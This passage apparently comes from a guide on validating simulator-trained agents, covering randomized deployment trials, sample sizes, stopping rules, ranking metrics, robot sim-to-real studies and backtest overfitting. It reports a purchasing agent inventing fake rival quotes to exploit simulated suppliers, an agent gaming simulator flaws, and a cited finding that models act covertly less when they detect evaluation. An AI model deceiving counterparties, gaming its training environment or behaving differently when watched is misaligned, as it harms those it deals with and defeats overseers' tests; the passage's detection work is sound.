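| | Agent's lead in the learned simulator | Agent's lead with real suppliers |
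|---|---|---|
| Before training | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| After round 1 | $1.30 | $1.00 |
| After round 2 | $3.10 | $0.90 |

The real leads have a standard error of about 40 cents, so the differences between the columns in the first two rows could be chance, but the $2.20 difference after round 2 is too large to be. The company reads the agent's best simulated negotiations and finds that the agent has started inventing cheaper quotes from rivals. The simulated suppliers always match the invented price, while real ones ask to see the quote. Before starting another round, the company goes back to the agent from round 1, adds some of the real suppliers' replies to the simulator's training data, and checks that the new simulated suppliers ask for proof.

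## Checking the result with a trial in deployment

Every score the purchasing company has used came from a simulator, except those from a few batches of negotiations with real suppliers. To learn what the agent saves in deployment, the company has to let it buy real parts. Traders routinely start a new strategy with small positions, and roboticists routinely repeat simulated tests on hardware. A trial of an agent that uses tools can likewise start small and run under real conditions, and it can use random assignment, as medical trials do.

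### Designing a small trial

The company pairs incoming orders that are for the same kind of part and similar quantities. It then flips a coin to decide which order in each pair goes to the agent and which to the scripted buyer. Without the coin, a manager could end up giving the agent the easy orders. If steel prices fall during the trial, both buyers save more, and the difference between their savings hardly changes.

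Before the first order, the company writes down what it expects and how it will respond to each possible result. The original simulator implies a lead of $5 per order. The lead fell to 67 cents after the repairs, charges and filter, and to 40 cents on fresh simulated orders. Unless the company commits to one of these figures beforehand, someone can later claim that a lead of $1 confirms whichever figure is convenient.

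The company should also predict the results of individual steps, which often take fewer orders to test than savings do. For example, suppliers answer every request for a quote in the first simulator but not in the second team's. The agent sends eight requests per order, so 63 orders produce about 500 requests. If suppliers answer 80 percent of them, the trial will measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points, provided the replies are independent. This would be enough to reject the first simulator's assumption, even if the savings are still too noisy to interpret.

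During the trial, the agent has a spending cap, can buy only from approved suppliers, and can't edit the accounts from which the company calculates savings. An employee approves unusual purchases. If the employee blocks a bad order, the result reflects the employee's decisions as well as the agent's, so the log should record every blocked order and what it would have cost. If the cap excludes large orders, the company has to recalculate its prediction for the remaining orders.

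Trial orders should look like any other orders to the agent, because a language model that recognizes a test may behave differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

### How many orders the trial needs

For two buyers with $n$ orders each, the standard formula is

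$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the lead to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of savings among comparable orders. The 1.96 comes from a 5 percent two-sided test, and the 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the lead is $\delta$. The standard deviation of savings is $20 across all orders, but suppose it is only $10 among orders for similar parts and quantities.

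| Lead to detect | Where the figure came from | Orders per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Original simulator | 63 |
| $2.50 | After limiting suppliers' stock | about 250 |
| $1.50 | After charging for requests | about 700 |
| $0.67 | After excluding suppliers with few records | about 3,500 |
| $0.40 | On fresh simulated orders | about 9,800 |

Suppose the company runs 63 pairs of orders and the agent leads by 50 cents. The standard error is $1.78, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about −$3 to $4. The company can reject the $5 claim, but the agent could still be 67 cents better than the script, no better, or $2 worse.

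If the true lead is 67 cents, a trial of this size will rule out a lead of $5 about two-thirds of the time. It will find the agent significantly better only about 6 percent of the time. A significant result would also mislead the company about the size of the lead, because the measured lead must be at least $3.49 to be significant, more than five times the true lead.

A larger trial may not be worth running. If the company places 2,000 orders a year, it would need three and a half years to collect 3,500 for each buyer, and the answer would be worth only $1,340 a year. The company could reasonably choose the script because it is simpler, or the agent because it frees up an employee.

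Letting both buyers request quotes for the same order reduces the noise. In the earlier negotiation checks, 400 shared orders gave a standard error of 40 cents. With the same noise per order, about 1,100 orders would be enough to detect a difference of 67 cents. But a supplier who gets two requests for the same bolts may answer the second one differently. Also, only one buyer can place the order and find out whether the parts arrive.

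### When to stop

The company needs one stopping rule for harm and another for evidence. To limit harm, it might end the trial as soon as the agent exceeds its permissions, or when the agent's total savings fall $300 behind the script's. The $300 limit keeps the loss from a bad agent small, and if the agent and the script are equally good, bad luck will trigger it in fewer than 1 percent of trials with 63 pairs.

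The significance threshold has to be stricter if the company checks the data more than once. If it checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result that passes a 5 percent test, it will wrongly find a difference between two equally good buyers about 14 percent of the time. Using a 1.6 percent threshold at each check brings that rate back to 5 percent.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking several robot policies. Engineers can check the results as often as they like, because the p-value for each pair of policies stays valid whenever they stop testing. Once the method has ranked one pair, it transfers that pair's share of the permitted error to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. In a comparison of four policies, the method needed about half as many hardware trials as a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction.

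The method still had difficulty separating policies that performed similarly. RoboArena is a shared benchmark in which many people test policies on real robots. Using 5,106 RoboArena trials of seven policies, the method could only place the two weakest below the rest. It left the other five tied, and their average progress scores were between 40 and 46 percent. RoboArena's own ranking method put all seven in order, but that order changed as the number of trials rose from 2,450 to 5,106.

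AnyRank can also use simulated scores to decide which comparisons to attempt first, but this saved few real trials even when the simulator was good. For a towel-folding task in which simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.89, it reduced the number of real trials from 204 to 195.

### From simulated orders to full size

Traders usually move a strategy into the market in stages. They first let it make decisions on live prices without sending orders, which they call paper trading. They then trade small amounts of real money and gradually increase them if the results remain good.

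| Stage | Purchasing agent | Flaws it can reveal | Flaws it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated orders on live data | Chooses suppliers for today's orders while the script does the buying | Future information, memorized history, late or missing data | Unrealistic prices and quantities, failed deliveries |
| Small real positions | Places a few orders under a spending cap | Fees, delays, unfilled orders, short deliveries | Market impact, limited stock |
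| Gradual scaling | Handles more orders, then larger ones | Market impact, limited stock, reactions from suppliers and rivals | Rare events, such as a major supplier's bankruptcy |

Gencay's planted strategy, which used the next day's returns, would fail on its first day of paper trading because those returns would not exist yet. Paper trading is a much weaker test of execution, because the tester still has to assume that somebody would have accepted each order.

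A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at larger sizes. In the earlier share-trading example, the same signal made money with 1,000 shares and lost it with 10,000, so a trader who tested it at the smaller size and then multiplied the position by ten would lose money. Likewise, a purchasing trial with orders of fifty bolts can't show what happens when the company wants ten thousand. Each increase in size is therefore a new test and needs its own prediction.

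How long to stay at each stage is partly a matter of judgment. Wiecki, a data scientist at the trading platform Quantopian, wrote that the company required at least six months of data collected after a strategy was developed, and called the number "rather arbitrary." A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so a trial of that length can show that a backtested ratio of 35 was wrong, but it can't distinguish a good ratio of 1 from zero.

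### When the simulator picks the wrong policy

A company with several candidate agents also wants to know whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Suppose it tries three new purchasing agents in deployment, and one of them, agent C, has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator.

| Agent | Saving in the simulator | Saving in deployment | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $9 | $1 |
| B | $9 | $8 | $1 |
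| C | $12 | $6 | $6 |

Rank agreement counts how many pairs the simulator orders correctly. Here the simulator orders A and B correctly but gets the two pairs that include C wrong. Kendall's tau, a common summary, subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of correct ones and divides by the total, which gives $(1-2)/3 = -0.33$.

Tau treats all mistakes alike, although confusing two nearly equal agents does little harm. The *mean maximum rank violation* weights each mistake by the real difference between the two policies. If policy $i$ scores $S_i$ in the simulator and $R_i$ in deployment, it is

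$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A's worst mistake is its comparison with C, which is off by $3. B's worst mistake is $2 and C's is $3, so the average is $2.67. A value of zero would mean the simulator ordered every pair correctly.

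The mean maximum rank violation and the correlation between simulated and real scores can both look good while one agent exploits the simulator. The correlation for A, B and C is −0.79. If the company adds eight early checkpoints that save $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $7 in deployment, and the simulator overrates each by $1, the correlation rises to 0.90 and the mean maximum rank violation falls to 82 cents. But C still ranks first in simulation, and deploying it instead of A still costs $3 per order. The weak checkpoints are easy to rank, so they improve both statistics without making the simulator any better for choosing which agent to deploy. Comparing the agents' fidelity gaps identifies C, because its gap is $5 larger than any other agent's.

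Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They compared RoboArena's results for seven policies with scores from a learned simulator called Ctrl-World. The correlation was high across all seven, but one policy was far worse than the rest, with an average progress score of 5 percent. Among the other six, the correlation was 0.05, so using the simulator to choose between them would have been little better than chance.

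Another learned simulator seems to do better on the same benchmark. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its simulated ranking of eight policies, with GPT-4o scoring the episodes, closely matched RoboArena's real leaderboard. The correlation with the leaderboard improved as the researchers used more varied scenes and tasks. The simulation took 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

### Simulated and real robots in 2026

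Several research groups tested simulators against real robots in 2026. Most of the policies they used take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same physical robot arm. The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks while varying the visual conditions, layout, instruction wording or objects. They ran 20 simulated episodes and five real ones for each combination, 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes in total. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results and the mean maximum rank violation, where 0.030 means 3 percentage points of real success rate.

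| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Range across kinds of change | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.600 to 0.900 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.000 to 1.000 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no tests with new objects) | 0.400 | 0.200 to 0.700 | 0.128 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the instructions changed but no better than chance when the visual conditions changed, so a simulator's accuracy on one question may not carry over to another. The correlations are also rough estimates, since a random ordering of five policies has about a 12 percent chance of reaching a correlation of 0.7.

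REALM was also the only one of the three to reproduce the real robot's pattern, in which new objects lowered performance most, followed by new layouts. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real ones less well than with no fine-tuning, apparently because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks.

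In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes automatically from videos of real ones. They tested five existing policies on four of their tasks and, on three harder tasks, three policies fine-tuned on real demonstrations. The average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.911, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.018. The correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier system, was more than 0.59 lower on the same policies, but that comparison left out the brief fine-tuning on simulated data that improves PolaRiS's predictions.

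*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tests whether keeping only starting conditions in which a reference policy succeeds helps. This could remove broken tasks, which a scripted expert can also expose. Across five versions of robot policies and 3,876 episodes, Kendall's tau against published real results was 0.60 with or without the selection. The rank violation fell from 0.064 to 0.056, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.10, so it is unclear whether the selection helped.

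A ranking mistake can also be small even when the simulated success rate of one policy is far off. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies in simulation was also better on the real robot in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. In the ninth, which involved a cup, the first policy succeeded 40 percent of the time on the robot and 37.5 percent in simulation, while the second succeeded 35 percent of the time on the robot and 73.75 percent in simulation. Choosing the policy that did better in simulation would lower real success by only 5 points, but the second policy's fidelity gap was 41 points larger than the first's. A difference that large is a good reason to watch the simulated episodes.

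These results are weaker evidence about policies that reinforcement learning has optimized inside the simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues, for example, evaluated policies that had not been adapted to the simulator and so had no opportunity to learn its flaws. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a rising simulated score into real improvement. It therefore tests one skill at a time in many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder to overfit to any of them.

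An earlier study shows how much the source of the training data can matter. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of turning camera images into inputs for a robot policy. They ran 348 experiments with three robots and five tasks, including more than 110 hours on hardware. For four of the tasks, they trained one set of policies on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones.

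Results on a general simulated benchmark predicted the real results poorly, with a correlation of −0.475, while results in simulations built to match the real tasks had a correlation of 0.895. The higher correlation is partly due to differences between tasks, since reaching for a point was easier than pushing a cube in both settings. It also compares policies trained on simulated demonstrations and tested in simulation with separate policies trained on real demonstrations and tested on the robot. When the researchers moved the simulation-trained policies onto the robot, most failed. These policies had picked up a bottle in 70 to 87 percent of simulated attempts but never did so on the real arm. On the fifth task, navigation, policies trained by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned buildings transferred much better, and the best succeeded in 90 percent of real attempts.

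### What happened to trading strategies after launch

Finance has much longer records of how simulated results hold up. In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016) studied 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients. The typical strategy had a backtest of about 11 years and nearly five years of live results. LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live results. Only 18 of the strategies did at least as well live as in their backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio.

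The 2008 financial crisis doesn't account for the decline. A second comparison in Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) used only the three years before and after each launch, and the median loss was still 62 percent.

*Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, a Risk.net article, reports that the Sharpe ratios of strategies that banks had withdrawn fell 90 percent after launch, compared with the 73 percent that Suhonen and colleagues found. A study that includes only strategies still on sale therefore understates the decline, which is another example of survivorship bias.

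Amateur traders' backtests were even less informative. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, each with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as you would expect if users were selecting for luck.

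Investment funds show a similar decline. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don't live up to the backtesting* describes research by Huang, Song and Xiang on exchange-traded funds that follow rule-based indexes. The indexes had strong backtested results, but there was a loss of 0.44 percent after fees once the funds launched. The researchers blame data mining, meaning that fund companies searched past prices until they found rules that would have worked.

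### Overfitting, competition and changed markets

A trading strategy can earn less after launch even if its backtest was accurate. Other traders may discover the same pattern and compete away the profit, or the market may change for unrelated reasons. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated the effect of overfitting from that of competition. They took 97 published predictors of stock returns from 80 studies and divided each predictor's history into three periods. The first is the period the original researchers studied. The second runs from the end of their data to publication, 56 months on average, when few traders would have known about the predictor. The third begins with publication.

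A portfolio that bought the stocks a predictor favored and bet against those it disfavored earned an average of 0.58 percent a month in the first period. Compared with that period, returns were 26 percent lower in the second and 58 percent lower in the third, after allowing for differences between predictors.

Overfitting should reduce returns as soon as the original data end, but some traders may also have read the research before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as the maximum effect of overfitting. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictors from the published papers and traded on them. Other evidence supports this explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected stocks, and returns were lower for predictors that were cheap to trade on, where competition should be strongest.

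The bank strategies are harder to interpret because there is no comparable period between the end of the backtest and the launch. Suhonen and colleagues found that the most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This suggests overfitting, since a complex strategy has more settings to tune, but LeCompte notes that markets may also have adapted. If banks tend to launch a strategy after its style of investing has done well, returns may also fall because the good run ends. Comparing the strategy with others of the same style would help isolate that effect.

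The purchasing company can make a similar comparison if it keeps sending a random tenth of its orders to the scripted buyer after launch. Suppose the agent saves $6.30 per order in its first months and the script saves $5.60. A year later the agent saves only $5.00. If the script has fallen to $4.30, saving money has become harder for both, and the agent is still 70 cents ahead. If the script still saves $5.60, the agent now does worse than the script. Its suppliers may have learned how it negotiates, or rival companies may be using similar agents to buy from the same low-priced suppliers. An error in the original simulator is a less likely cause, because it would usually have hurt the agent in its first months too.
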